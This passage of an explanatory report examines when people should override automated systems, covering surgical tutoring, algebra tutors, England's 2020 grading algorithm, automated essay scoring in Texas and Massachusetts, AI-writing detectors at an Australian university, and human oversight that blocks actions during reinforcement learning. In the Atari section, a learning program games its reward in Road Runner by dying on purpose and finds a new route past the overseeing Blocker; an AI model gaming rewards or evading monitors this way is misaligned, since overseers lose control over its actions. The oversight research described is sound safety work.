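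The results were less consistent across the practice attempts. On the fifth attempt, both groups with a resident did better than the group that heard the software. On the sixth, which students completed without advice, the three groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. Giglio and colleagues think this may be because the students were tired. The students whose resident spoke freely still had a lower risk of bleeding and injury on that attempt than those who had heard the software, so some of the benefit seems to have lasted.

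*Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*, a commentary in the same journal by Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman (2025), emphasises the value of a human voice. It reports that the students who heard the script from a resident also outperformed those taught by the software in the realistic operation. Their average was only 0.03 points higher, and the trial found no significant difference. The evidence that a human voice helps even when the words are the same comes from the fifth practice attempt. In the realistic operation, the resident's freedom to choose the words seems to have mattered more.

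This conclusion depends heavily on one resident, who taught all 28 students in the third group. He may have been a better teacher than the two who read from the script. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with several residents in each group to rule this out.

Another weakness is that the same software that alerted the residents to errors also graded the final operation, so the trial shows that students came closer to the software's standard of good surgery. An experienced surgeon watching the recordings might have ranked them differently. The students were also beginners, and in the realistic operation even the best group's average was on the novice side of the scale. It is unknown whether a surgeon in training would benefit in a real operating theatre.

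Students whose resident spoke freely did better, but they also reported more mental effort than those who heard the software, by 0.56 points on a five-point scale, and more emotions such as frustration and fear. The researchers had expected less of both. Pugh and colleagues point out that some difficulty can make learning last longer, but one session can't show whether it did here.

*Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial from the same laboratory, in which the software did better than human instructors. Giglio and colleagues explain that the instructors in that trial couldn't see the software's error data and had to rely on what they observed. Together, the two trials suggest that instructors do better with the data than without it. But no single trial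 has compared instructors with and without the data, so the evidence comes from comparing different students and different instructors.

Software without an instructor can also teach the wrong thing. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* compared medical students who used an AI-enhanced curriculum, students without that help, and skilled surgeons. According to a summary by Giglio and colleagues, the curriculum made some measures of efficiency worse. A student who concentrates on the measures that the software corrects may neglect the others, and an instructor watching the whole operation might notice.

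### When an override helps and when it hurts

Moving algebra students on early probably hurt them on average, whereas a resident who could depart from the software's wording probably helped. Holstein and colleagues offer a way to compare these cases. They describe teaching as a cycle of perceiving what a learner is doing, choosing a response and carrying it out in pursuit of a goal. A person and a program can strengthen or weaken each other at each of these points.

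A teacher's goal may differ from the one the software was designed for. Cognitive Tutor is designed to have students master each skill in turn. A teacher whose students take a state test in April may want them to have seen every topic, even if they learn some poorly. Overriding the software can serve that goal and still lower a student's score on the researchers' algebra test. Holstein and colleagues therefore judge an override by the goal it serves or harms, and they note that the teacher's goal may conflict with good teaching practice.

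Teachers and software also have different information. A teacher may know that a student's father is ill, or hear the student correctly explain a step that she keeps mistyping. The teacher can also notice a long pause before the student enters anything. The software has a record of every answer since September, and can identify a student who avoids asking for help while the teacher is busy elsewhere in the room. An override is most likely to help when it rests on something the software couldn't have recorded, and most likely to hurt when the teacher discards a pattern without having looked at it.

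In the algebra lessons, a teacher who moved a student because the class was ahead used no information about what the student could do. The software's estimate that the student hadn't mastered the section could be correct, and the teacher might have agreed with it. In the surgical trial, the resident accepted the software's measurements showing that the student was pressing too hard, and used his own knowledge to decide how to tell her.

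The two overrides also differed in what replaced the machine's choice. Reassignment moved a student from practising one section to practising another, and nothing replaced the practice she lost unless the teacher also explained the missing skill to her in person. The resident replaced one piece of advice with another when the student needed it. This may explain the different results better than any general difference between human and machine judgement, although neither study tested it.

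Attention probably played a part too. The resident had one student and a signal for every error, while a teacher with thirty students at different points in the course can't study each record before she acts. Holstein and colleagues describe Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses that directs a teacher's attention during the lesson to students the tutoring software may not be able to help on its own.

Software could also help teachers when they override it. Holstein and colleagues propose that teachers tell the program their goals, so that it can help them decide when to move a student ahead with the least harm to her learning. The teacher would still make the decision. If a teacher moves a student past a section on negative numbers, for example, the program could list the two skills she hasn't learned and add problems on them to later sections, so that she gets some of the practice she missed.

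Teachers can also change a rule in advance instead of correcting its results one student at a time. *When the Finish Line Moves*, whose authors include Adam Sales and Neil Heffernan, examines a mathematics platform on which teachers choose whether students receive a similar extra problem after a mistake. A teacher can make this choice once for the whole class, calmly, before the lesson. But the setting applies equally to a student who made a slip and one who understood nothing, so she may still need to make exceptions.

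A teacher who moves a student on too early in October can send her back the next day, but in the last week before the test there is no time left for her to go back. In the Cognitive Tutor records, only 2 per cent of reassignments in the first year and 8 per cent in the second moved a student to an earlier unit, and many reassignments came late in the school year.

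## Marks, grades and accusations of cheating

A student with the wrong exam grade or an accusation of cheating on her record may lose a university place or a job, which is more serious than the practice she loses when a teacher moves her past a section of algebra.

### How a model set England's grades in 2020

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. Students would instead get the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to the *Executive summary* (2020) from Ofqual, England's exam regulator. For each subject, schools sent the exam boards a "centre assessment grade" for each student and ranked the students from strongest to weakest.

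*How Ofqual Standardises Grades*, an explanation for families, points out that teachers had no chance to agree on a common standard, so some schools were probably more generous than others. Ofqual designed a statistical model to even this out and keep national results close to those of earlier years. After a consultation, it decided to give a school's past results more weight than its teachers' grades where this would make the results more realistic. It also decided to ignore trends, so a school that had improved every year got no credit for it.

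Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) calls the method the "direct centre-level performance approach". For A levels, the exams that most English universities use to select students, it worked roughly like this:

1. The model took the share of the school's recent students who had received each grade in the subject.
2. It adjusted each share according to whether this year's students had done better or worse than their predecessors in their exams at 16.
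3. It handed out the resulting grades in the teachers' rank order, starting at the top.
4. The exam boards made a further adjustment to keep the national totals in line.

The second step used the formula *C + r(q − p)*. *C* is the share of past students at the school who got the grade. *q* is the share that national data predict for this year's students, *p* is the same prediction for the past students, and *r* is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier exam results are known.

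Suppose 10 per cent of a college's past physics students got the top grade. Based on national data, 20 per cent of this year's students and 15 per cent of the past ones would be predicted to get it, and everybody's earlier results are known. The share of this year's students who get the top grade is then 10 + (20 − 15) = 15 per cent, or three in a class of 20. If the teachers had awarded six top grades, the students they ranked fourth, fifth and sixth all drop a grade, however good their work was.

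In a class of 20, the teachers' grades had no effect, and only their ranking of the students counted. In very small classes, the model kept the teachers' grades, because a handful of past results predicts little. This helped independent schools, which tend to have smaller classes.

When students received their A-level results on 13 August, 39.1 per cent of grades in England were lower than teachers had proposed. Most of these were one grade lower, but about 3.5 per cent of all grades were lower by two or more. Only about 2 per cent were higher.

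### Why appeals came too late

The results were formally reversible, since an exam board could always issue a new grade. But universities were confirming places on the same day, and their offers required particular grades. A student who missed her offer by one grade had to win an appeal before the university filled her place or the course began.

Only the student's school could appeal. It could argue that somebody had used the wrong data or that past students were a poor guide to this year's. It couldn't argue simply that she was better than her grade, which was the complaint most students had. The model contained no information about their individual work for a reviewer to re-examine.

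Schools also had no time to prepare. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that Ofqual published its account of the model and its requirements for exam boards on results day. Two days earlier, the government had promised that students could appeal on the basis of their mock exam results. Ofqual published the rules for this on Saturday 15 August and withdrew them the same evening.

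Students had until 7 September, sixteen working days after the results, to meet their university offers. About 280,000 grades had been lowered, so appeals against one in ten would have meant 28,000 cases. If each took half an hour, 120 full-time reviewers could have finished them in time. The exam boards might have found that many people, but the reviewers would also have needed evidence about each student and a rule for weighing it, and they had neither by the first weekend.

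On Monday 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the policy of imposing the model's grades. Students instead received their teachers' grade or the model's, whichever was higher. The same rule applied to the results of GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, which came out three days later, so most of those students never received a lowered grade.

The override was complete and fast, but it couldn't put every student back where they would have been, because some universities had already filled their courses. The government lifted its limit on student numbers to help universities admit more people, but some students still had to wait until 2021 for a place. Ministers had corrected the wrongly lowered grades by going back to the teachers' grades, which also meant giving up on correcting the generous ones. About 38 per cent of A-level grades were then an A or better, compared with about 25 per cent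 in 2019.

Schools could have reviewed their own results in July, before anyone outside had acted on them. Teachers might have objected to every lowered grade, and the boards would then have had to separate the valid objections from the rest. But the boards would have had several weeks to do this, and the objections would have exposed the model's worst results before any university saw them. Teachers had helped produce the grades by ranking every student, but nobody with the power to reject an individual student's final grade looked at it before it took effect.

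### Which answers a person reads in Texas

England's model gave students grades for exams that nobody had sat. Marking software grades work the student has done, and a human can read the same work afterwards. Texas marks the written answers in STAAR, its state tests for schools, this way.

The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that Texas redesigned its tests to include six to seven times as many written answers, which take a long time to score. The Texas Education Agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023. In 2024, with software doing the first scoring, it expected to need fewer than 2,000. The Dallas Express puts the estimated cost of the human scoring that the agency wanted to reduce at $15–20 million a year.

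To build the scoring engine, the agency collected 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds. The engine learned which features go with which scores, and it assigns each new answer the score a human would probably have given. If the human scorers undervalued an unusual style, the engine can learn to undervalue it too.

The engine scores every answer, and at least 25 per cent then go to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency. Some go because the engine has low confidence in its score or has attached a "condition code", a label for answers that don't fit the ordinary scale, such as off-topic ones. Others go so that the agency can compare human scores with the engine's during scoring. When a person scores an answer, that score becomes the official one, according to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from ESC Region 13, a regional body that supports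 schools.

A person decides the score for about a quarter of the answers. For the rest, the engine's score takes effect without anyone reading the answer. Whether this is good enough depends on which answers go to people.

The agency's own evaluation, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, found that the engine did badly on answers it scored with low confidence, which is an encouraging sign that the routing finds answers that are hard to score. But routing by confidence never sends a reader the answers that the engine scores wrongly with high confidence. Only a random sample can show how common those mistakes are. The agency reports that every question met its full set of criteria on such a sample, which is reassuring about the average student but less so about a student whose writing is unusual.

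Critics pointed to a sharp rise in zeros. About eight in ten written answers on the English II exam received no points in the autumn round, which the engine scored, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when only humans scored. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, argues that the rise casts doubt on the claim that the engine matches human scorers. The agency attributes the rise to the many autumn test-takers who have failed the test before.

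Both could be partly right, and comparing two groups of students can't settle it. Human scorers would have to rescore a random sample of the autumn answers that the engine gave zero, without knowing the engine's score. If they also gave zero to nearly all of them, the agency's explanation would be enough. Before it introduced the system, the agency compared the engine with human scorers on the same answers from spring 2023, but that group included fewer students retaking the test.

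Texas has since decided to replace STAAR with shorter tests starting in the 2027–28 school year. Any test that includes writing will still raise the problem of choosing which answers a person reads.

### A scoring fault in Massachusetts

In 2025, a temporary technical fault in AI scoring gave the wrong score to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the MCAS, Massachusetts's state tests, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The errors affected 145 school districts. The state described this as an average of one or two students per district, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is almost ten each, so one of the figures must be wrong or count something different.

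Kang complains in *An open letter about AI grading children's essays* that people re-read only about 10 per cent of the essays. His is a personal blog, but NBC10 Boston, the television station that broke the story, gave the same proportion. It also reported that a teacher in Lowell discovered the problem when she read her own pupils' essays and saw that the scores didn't fit.

A re-reading of 10 per cent of the essays could have missed such a fault. If the sample was random, about 140 of its roughly 75,000 essays, or one in 536, had a faulty score. Two careful human readers disagree about far more essays than that, so 140 extra disagreements would have been hard to notice. Because the fault was temporary, an analyst who sorted the disagreements by when the engine scored each essay might have seen them cluster. Correcting all 140 scores would still have left the other 1,260 faulty scores unchanged.

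Unlike a paid scorer, the teacher in Lowell knew what her pupils could do. She also saw the results before they were final, because Massachusetts sends districts preliminary scores and gives them time to report problems. The state had the wrongly scored essays scored again. English schools had no such preliminary scores in 2020. Preliminary scores work best where somebody reads the essays alongside them, and a district that only checked its averages would probably have seen nothing wrong.

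The harm to pupils was probably small, because in 2024 Massachusetts voters had abolished the requirement to pass the MCAS to graduate. The same fault in an exam that decides university places could have affected admission for a few hundred pupils.

### England's rule against AI as the sole marker

Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explains that its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that AI might introduce bias, mistakes and marks that no one can explain. It doesn't regard a program as AI if people have fixed the marking rules in advance and the program can't go beyond them, so exam boards can still use a computer to check numerical answers against a key.

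Ofqual confirmed this position in January 2026. In Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), Jo Handford and Joanna Williamson write that AI is "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". One of their arguments is that a language model may give an unreliable explanation for a mark, or none. Students in England can challenge an exam mark and have somebody review it, and the reviewer needs to know why the first marker gave it.

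This argument is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer can mark the script again without knowing the reasons for the first mark. It is stronger for a student deciding whether to appeal. If she can't find out why she lost four marks, she can only guess whether a review is worth requesting.

The objection is also stronger for some types of software than for others. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, compares several. Older engines that score essays by measurable features always give the same essay the same mark, and experts can trace how they arrived at it. A large language model may give the same essay different marks on different days, and its stated confidence doesn't necessarily match its accuracy. A mismatch would matter for any system like Texas's, which relies on the engine to identify uncertain marks.

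Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for automated marking in the right conditions, but finds no general case for it in the current evidence. She considers having humans re-mark all or some of the scripts after software has marked them, or having experts only monitor the statistics. If people re-marked every script, the exam board would save little or nothing. In 2023 England had 70,000 markers for 15 million scripts, according to Schools Week. If people re-marked a quarter of them, as in Texas, they would still have 3.75 million scripts to mark.

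Ofqual is more comfortable with AI checking human markers. Its chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January that AI could detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. Because a person does the marking and AI only flags possible problems, a false alarm means an examiner has to look again, but it doesn't change the student's mark.

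Ofqual replaced its 2024 policy with a new version on 16 July 2026. Its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to a notice from BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children. Bauckham said in a speech that month that AI makes mistakes, invents things and reflects biases when it marks, and that it can go beyond the rules people set for it in cases they hadn't foreseen. Dyson (2026), in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, also reports his view that AI has great potential to cut costs and increase accuracy elsewhere in the exam system.

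In November 2026 the argument moved to coursework, which teachers mark themselves. Guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the exam boards, lets teachers use AI to help with this marking. The April 2025 edition of JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) already had an appendix with examples of AI in marking, but the permission now drew wide attention. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's, a London school, called the permission preposterous. He objected that teachers had no training in marking with AI, that they could use any chatbot, and that families couldn't tell whether a person had judged the work.

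Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* reports that the JCQ replied that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking, and Ofqual replied that professional human judgement is essential. Both answers leave open how much human involvement is enough, which Williamson calls a key regulatory question. A teacher who skims an essay and copies the chatbot's mark breaks the rule, but her mark sheet looks the same as a careful marker's. A simple improvement would be for the teacher to record her own mark before seeing the chatbot's. She would then have to read the essay, and the school could compare the two marks.

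### From a flag to an accusation at an Australian university

If a marker gives an essay the wrong mark, a second marker can read it and correct the mark. An accusation of having used AI is harder to check, because the essay may look the same whether or not the student wrote it. AI-text detectors estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. They produce a percentage but don't identify a passage that a reviewer could compare with a source.

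The Australian Catholic University (ACU) used a detector made by Turnitin, an American company whose software also looks for copied text. In October 2025 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that ACU had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them involving AI. The university called the figures substantially overstated.

In such a case, the detector gave a lecturer a score for an essay, and the lecturer could refer the student for investigation. The student received an email about an "academic integrity concern" and had to respond. According to the ABC, the university asked students for notes, drafts and even internet search histories. A member of staff then decided the case. The detector could not impose a penalty itself, so there was formally a human in the loop.

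One nursing student, whom the ABC calls Madeleine, was on a placement and applying for her first job when she received an email accusing her of cheating. Her transcript recorded that the university had withheld her results, and she believes this was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate position. The university took six months to clear her, and by then the employers had made their hiring decisions.

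ACU said that it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, or about 1,500 of the 6,000, and that it immediately dropped cases where the detector's report was the only evidence. Review often changed the outcome, then, and many students were investigated before being cleared. The share dismissed isn't the detector's error rate, because some referrals had nothing to do with AI, some guilty students may have been cleared, and some honest ones may have accepted a penalty because they couldn't prove their innocence. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

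### Why a rare false alarm still accuses many people

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 80 per cent of the essays AI wrote and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many students cheated.

| | 1,000 essays by AI | 100 essays by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 800 | 80 |
| Honest essays flagged | 90 | 99 |
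| Honest share of all flags | 10% | 55% |

The false-alarm rate is 1 per cent in both columns, but where cheating is rare, more than half of the accused are innocent because the detector checks so many honest essays. A lecturer who hears that the tool is "99 per cent accurate" may take a flag as near-certain proof of cheating, when the odds are closer to even.

The risk also builds up for each student. If a student submits 30 essays during her degree and the errors are independent, her chance of at least one false flag is about 26 per cent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student who writes in short, predictable sentences may be flagged repeatedly while most of her classmates never are. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged about 61 per cent of them on average. Newer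 detectors may do much better, but even one with a low average error rate can have a high error rate for some students.

A second AI-writing detector adds little evidence. If both programs react to plain vocabulary, they will tend to make the same mistake about the same student, so a lecturer who treats their results as independent will overestimate the evidence of cheating.

### What would clear an honest student

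In the right-hand column of the table, the odds that a flagged student cheated are 80 to 99. To clear her, a reviewer needs evidence that is much more common among honest students than among cheats. A document's version history can provide it. Suppose it shows her writing the essay over five evenings, deleting a paragraph and moving another, and such a history is 20 times as common among honest students as among cheats. The odds that she cheated then fall to 4 to 99, and the probability falls from 45 per cent to about 4 per cent.

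Notes, earlier drafts and marked-up sources can help in the same way. So can asking the student to explain her argument and how she reached it, though a nervous student may struggle to discuss an essay she wrote two months ago. Her earlier work is useful too. According to LBC's *Pupils who use AI to complete coursework face ‘life-altering’ penalties, Ofqual says*, Bauckham calls teachers' knowledge the "most powerful weapon" against AI cheating, because they notice when coursework doesn't match what a pupil has done before. A university lecturer with 400 students doesn't know their previous work well enough to do this.

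The same evidence can confirm a suspicion. In November 2024 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to make Hingham High School erase a student's punishment for using AI in a history project. After a detector flagged the student's script, the teacher checked the revision history, which showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours. His references also included books that don't exist. This evidence would have been strong even without the detector, which on its own would have given the school only a percentage.

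A missing version history proves much less, because the student may have written by hand or in a program that doesn't save versions. If the university treats missing drafts as a sign of guilt, she has to prove that she didn't cheat, and she may learn this only after she has thrown her notes away. It would be fairer to tell students at the start of the course what to keep.

Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications* reports that Ofqual has given exam boards similar advice. Boards may use technological tools to support an investigation, but should treat them as sources of evidence and not let them settle the matter, since they produce both false positives and false negatives. A student can lose a whole A level for cheating. LBC reports only 100 proven cases of plagiarism with AI in GCSEs, AS and A levels in England in summer 2025, up from 85 the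 year before. AI cases rose from 55.4 per cent of all student plagiarism cases in 2024 to 75 per cent in 2025, so the total fell from about 153 to about 133. The figures leave out students who cheated unnoticed and honest students whom a school investigated and cleared.

Flags from remote proctoring software, which watches candidates through their webcams, are easier to check than suspicions about an essay, because the recording shows what triggered the flag, whereas an essay contains no trace of who typed it. If the software flags a student for looking away from the screen, a reviewer can watch the recording and see that she glanced at a cat. The reviewer may still misread the recording, for instance if a candidate has a tic or looks up when she thinks. Ofqual told exam boards in December 2023 that using AI as the only remote invigilator was unlikely to comply with its rules.

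Ofqual has begun to doubt that even a careful reviewer can decide whether coursework is a student's own. On 18 November 2026, Bauckham wrote in Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* that it is "increasingly difficult to establish reliably" whether unsupervised work is entirely the student's own. Ofqual will soon propose changes to coursework in A-level history and the three A-level English subjects. In an interview with the Press Association, Bauckham mentioned more supervision, or a written or spoken exam linked to the coursework. A teacher who watches students write, or routinely questions all of them about their essays, has evidence about authorship before anyone makes an accusation.

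## People who block an AI's actions while it is being trained

In the cases so far, the learner was a person. People who train AI models also have to decide when to step in.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, which are numbers that depend on the results. A robot arm that earns a point for each cup it puts on a shelf moves almost at random at first and gradually learns to repeat the movements that earn points. It learns what to avoid in the same way, so it may have to drop one cup before it becomes less likely to drop the next. Engineers can replace a broken cup, but if the arm has to hit a technician before it learns to keep away from people, the training has already done irreversible harm.

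### Blocking catastrophes in three Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train programs without a single serious mistake. They call an action catastrophic if the human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, for example, but it may never hit a pedestrian. Their scheme works like this:

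1. The program proposes an action, and a person sees it along with the current state of the game.
2. If the action is catastrophic, the person blocks it and substitutes a safe one. The program gets a penalty instead of a reward.
3. The computer stores every proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
4. The researchers use these records to train a second program, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions.
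5. Once the Blocker does well on examples it wasn't trained on, it takes over from the person for good.

The paper describes the person as "in the loop", but actions go ahead unless the person blocks them, so strictly speaking the person is "on the loop".

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an event in each game to count as one. Two researchers acted as overseers and watched every frame for the first 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then supervised at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours.

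| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The player dies on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Without oversight, the programs caused over 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight succeeded in Pong and Space Invaders, but these were easy cases because an overseer could prevent all of the catastrophes at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would be harder to prevent, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier, when an overseer may see nothing wrong.

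In Road Runner, a program can score more by dying at a precise moment and replaying part of the first level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably missed this because the position looked unlike its training examples. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of what it had been. Some of the failure therefore came from the overseers' errors, which the Blocker had learned to imitate.

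The researchers also tested whether large penalties could prevent catastrophes without anyone blocking actions. Programs trained this way never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a program loses old knowledge as it learns new things. Even after one program had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A trainer therefore can't stop supervising a program just because it has behaved well for a while.

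### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a formula:

*C = t × ρ × N*

The total time the person spends is *C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*, where *t* is the time she needs for each observation, *ρ* is the number of observations she has to go through for each catastrophe, and *N* is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, *ρ* was 166 and *N* was 120, so *C* was 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

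That figure is low because an untrained program constantly attempts catastrophes. Once the program had learned to avoid them, *ρ* rose to about 100,000. As the program improves, the person has to wait longer for each example. If the researchers had started with a program that already avoided catastrophes, they would have needed 9.6 million seconds, or 333 eight-hour working days, to teach it to keep a paddle away from the bottom of the screen.

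An overseer who took 0.1 seconds per observation, which the researchers regard as the limit for a human, would still need two weeks around the clock to do the same job. Programs that learn from less experience may not reduce that time, because they soon stop attempting catastrophes and the Blocker gets too few examples to learn from. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues expect that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

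One suggestion is to let the person rest while the program is far from danger. But then something has to detect when the person is needed again, and it must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

### Who calls for help

Later researchers have studied systems in which either the person or the robot decides when the person should step in. Much of this work uses *imitation learning*, in which a robot copies a person's actions instead of learning from rewards.

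*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person decide when to take over. In its test, a driver first demonstrates how to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The program then drives while she watches. When she thinks it is heading for trouble, she takes sole control by turning the steering wheel, steers back to safety and presses a button to hand control back. The program adds only these recoveries to its training data.

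In simulation, the program learned faster and more steadily than programs trained by two older methods, as measured by how often each left the road or hit a car. One older method used only demonstrations. The other switched control between driver and program at random from moment to moment. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the switching made the steering feel delayed and led the driver to give worse examples.

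The weakness of relying on a person to decide when to step in is that they have to watch all the time. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable where the person can't quickly recognise a dangerous situation and react. In their tests with a real car and simulated obstacles, a separate safety driver monitored the car throughout.

With robot-called help, the person can do something else until the robot needs her. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, describe a method that calls her when the situation is unfamiliar or the robot is likely to fail:

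1. The person demonstrates the task, and the robot learns to copy her. It also learns to estimate its chance of success from any position.
2. She sets a budget, for example calls in 1 per cent of time steps.
3. At each step, the software calculates *novelty* and *risk*. Novelty is how much several versions of the robot's control program disagree about the next move. Risk is one minus the estimated chance of success.
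4. If either number exceeds its threshold, the robot calls her. The software sets each threshold so that only the top 1 per cent of the positions the robot has already visited would exceed it.
5. She takes control until the robot's proposed moves are close to her own and the risk is low again.
6. After each attempt, the robot retrains on her corrections.

The researchers tested both kinds of help on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The first two rows of the table give averages for successful attempts during training.

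| | Person decides (HG-DAgger) | Robot calls (ThriftyDAgger) |
|---|---|---|
| Times the person took over | 1.49 | 0.88 |
| Actions the person took | 20.3 | 43.6 |
| Successes without help after training | 57 of 100 | 73 of 100 |

The robot that called for help learned more and interrupted the person less often, but each interruption was much longer. Hoque and colleagues measure the person's burden as *B = C × (L + I)*, where *C* is the number of takeovers, *L* is the time lost in switching and *I* is the number of actions per takeover. With the table's figures, the burden is smaller when the robot calls for help only if each switch takes more than about 38 time steps, and a whole attempt lasts at most 175. However, the formula leaves out the time the person spends watching, which is the main burden when she has to decide when to take over.

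In one study, ten volunteers each supervised three simulated robots at once. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average when they called for help, compared with 5.1 when the volunteers had to watch all three and decide when to step in. The volunteers also had time to play a card-matching game between calls. The study was small and covered only one task, but it supports having robots call for help when one person supervises several.

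A budget is suitable for mistakes that only waste time, but it is a poor safeguard against irreversible ones, because the thresholds depend on how a position ranks among earlier ones rather than on how much harm could follow. If 5 per cent of positions are dangerous and the budget is 1 per cent, the robot may go through most of the dangerous ones without calling anyone. It also won't call when it is confident and wrong, whereas a person who is watching might notice the mistake.

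### Learning to avoid what can't be undone

Another way to save labour is to have the software learn which actions it can undo. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two control programs for the same robot. The "forward" program learns the task, and the "reset" program learns to put everything back as it was. They take turns:

1. The forward program proposes an action.
2. The reset program estimates how well it could return to the starting position after that action.
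3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the action doesn't happen and the reset program takes over at once. Otherwise the robot carries out the action, and the forward program learns from the result.
4. At the end of the attempt, the reset program tries to restore the starting position and learns from how close it gets.
5. If it fails a set number of times in a row, a person resets the robot by hand.

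In the simplest version, the estimate is a probability. Suppose the threshold is 40 per cent and a robot is about to push a puck towards the edge of a table. If the reset program estimates a 30 per cent chance of getting the puck back, the robot doesn't push it. The reset program must approve every action, and a person is needed only after something has gone wrong.

On a small grid with squares the program couldn't leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without slowing learning. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually matched the performance of ordinary training while using half as many manual resets. These results all come from simulations. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the software can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one, which is the problem Saunders and colleagues wanted to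 solve.

In this research, "irreversible" usually means that the robot can't undo the result by itself. A mug on the floor counts, even though a person can pick it up in five seconds. A broken wine glass is much worse, but *Leave no Trace* treats both as one manual reset. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty. Someone would then have to decide in advance how bad each accident is, and no finite penalty seems right for injuring a technician.

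*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) uses the order of events to estimate whether an action can be undone, without human labels. If an egg always appears whole before it appears broken, an irreversible action probably happened in between. The inference can fail, because a robot that always opens a door before switching on a lamp also produces a fixed order of events, though it could easily undo both actions.

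*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises this approach for using one threshold in every situation and for offering no way to recover from a damaging action. Its method continually updates an estimate of how reversible each action is in each state, based on recent experience, and adds a rollback. Rollback is practical where a computer has saved the earlier state, but it can't undo physical damage such as a broken glass.

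*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learns to predict whether a robot can still recover, and calls a person when the estimated chance of recovery falls below 50 per cent. The person resets the robot and labels its latest experience so that the predictions improve.

The person labeling the log doesn't have to label every moment. Once the robot is stuck, it stays stuck, so she only has to find when it got stuck. If the log has 1,000 moments, she looks at the 500th. If the robot could still recover then, she looks at the 750th, and otherwise at the 250th. By continuing to halve the range, she can label the whole log with about ten checks. In a simulated task with a mug on a table, the program needed about 80 interventions and 1,021 labels, and one intervention covered roughly 25,000 steps.

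This greatly reduces the time people spend watching, but the call for help comes only when the robot is already stuck. Training also penalizes the program for getting stuck, so this happens less often over time. That is good enough for a mug, but if the first accident could injure somebody, the trainer needs a method that stops the action beforehand, as the overseers did in the Atari games.

### Robots that learn from corrections in 2025 and 2026

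Recent work has moved from simulations to real robot arms. According to the 2025 survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, people increasingly let the robot do most of a task and correct it only around difficult moments, instead of demonstrating the whole task. Researchers often compare their methods with HIL-SERL, in which an operator corrects a robot while it learns by reinforcement.

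*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested a new method, PACT, against an existing one of this kind on five tasks, from pressing to assembly. These are the averages:

| | Existing method | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate after training | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Share of steps under human control | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Training time | 80.7 minutes | 63.0 minutes |

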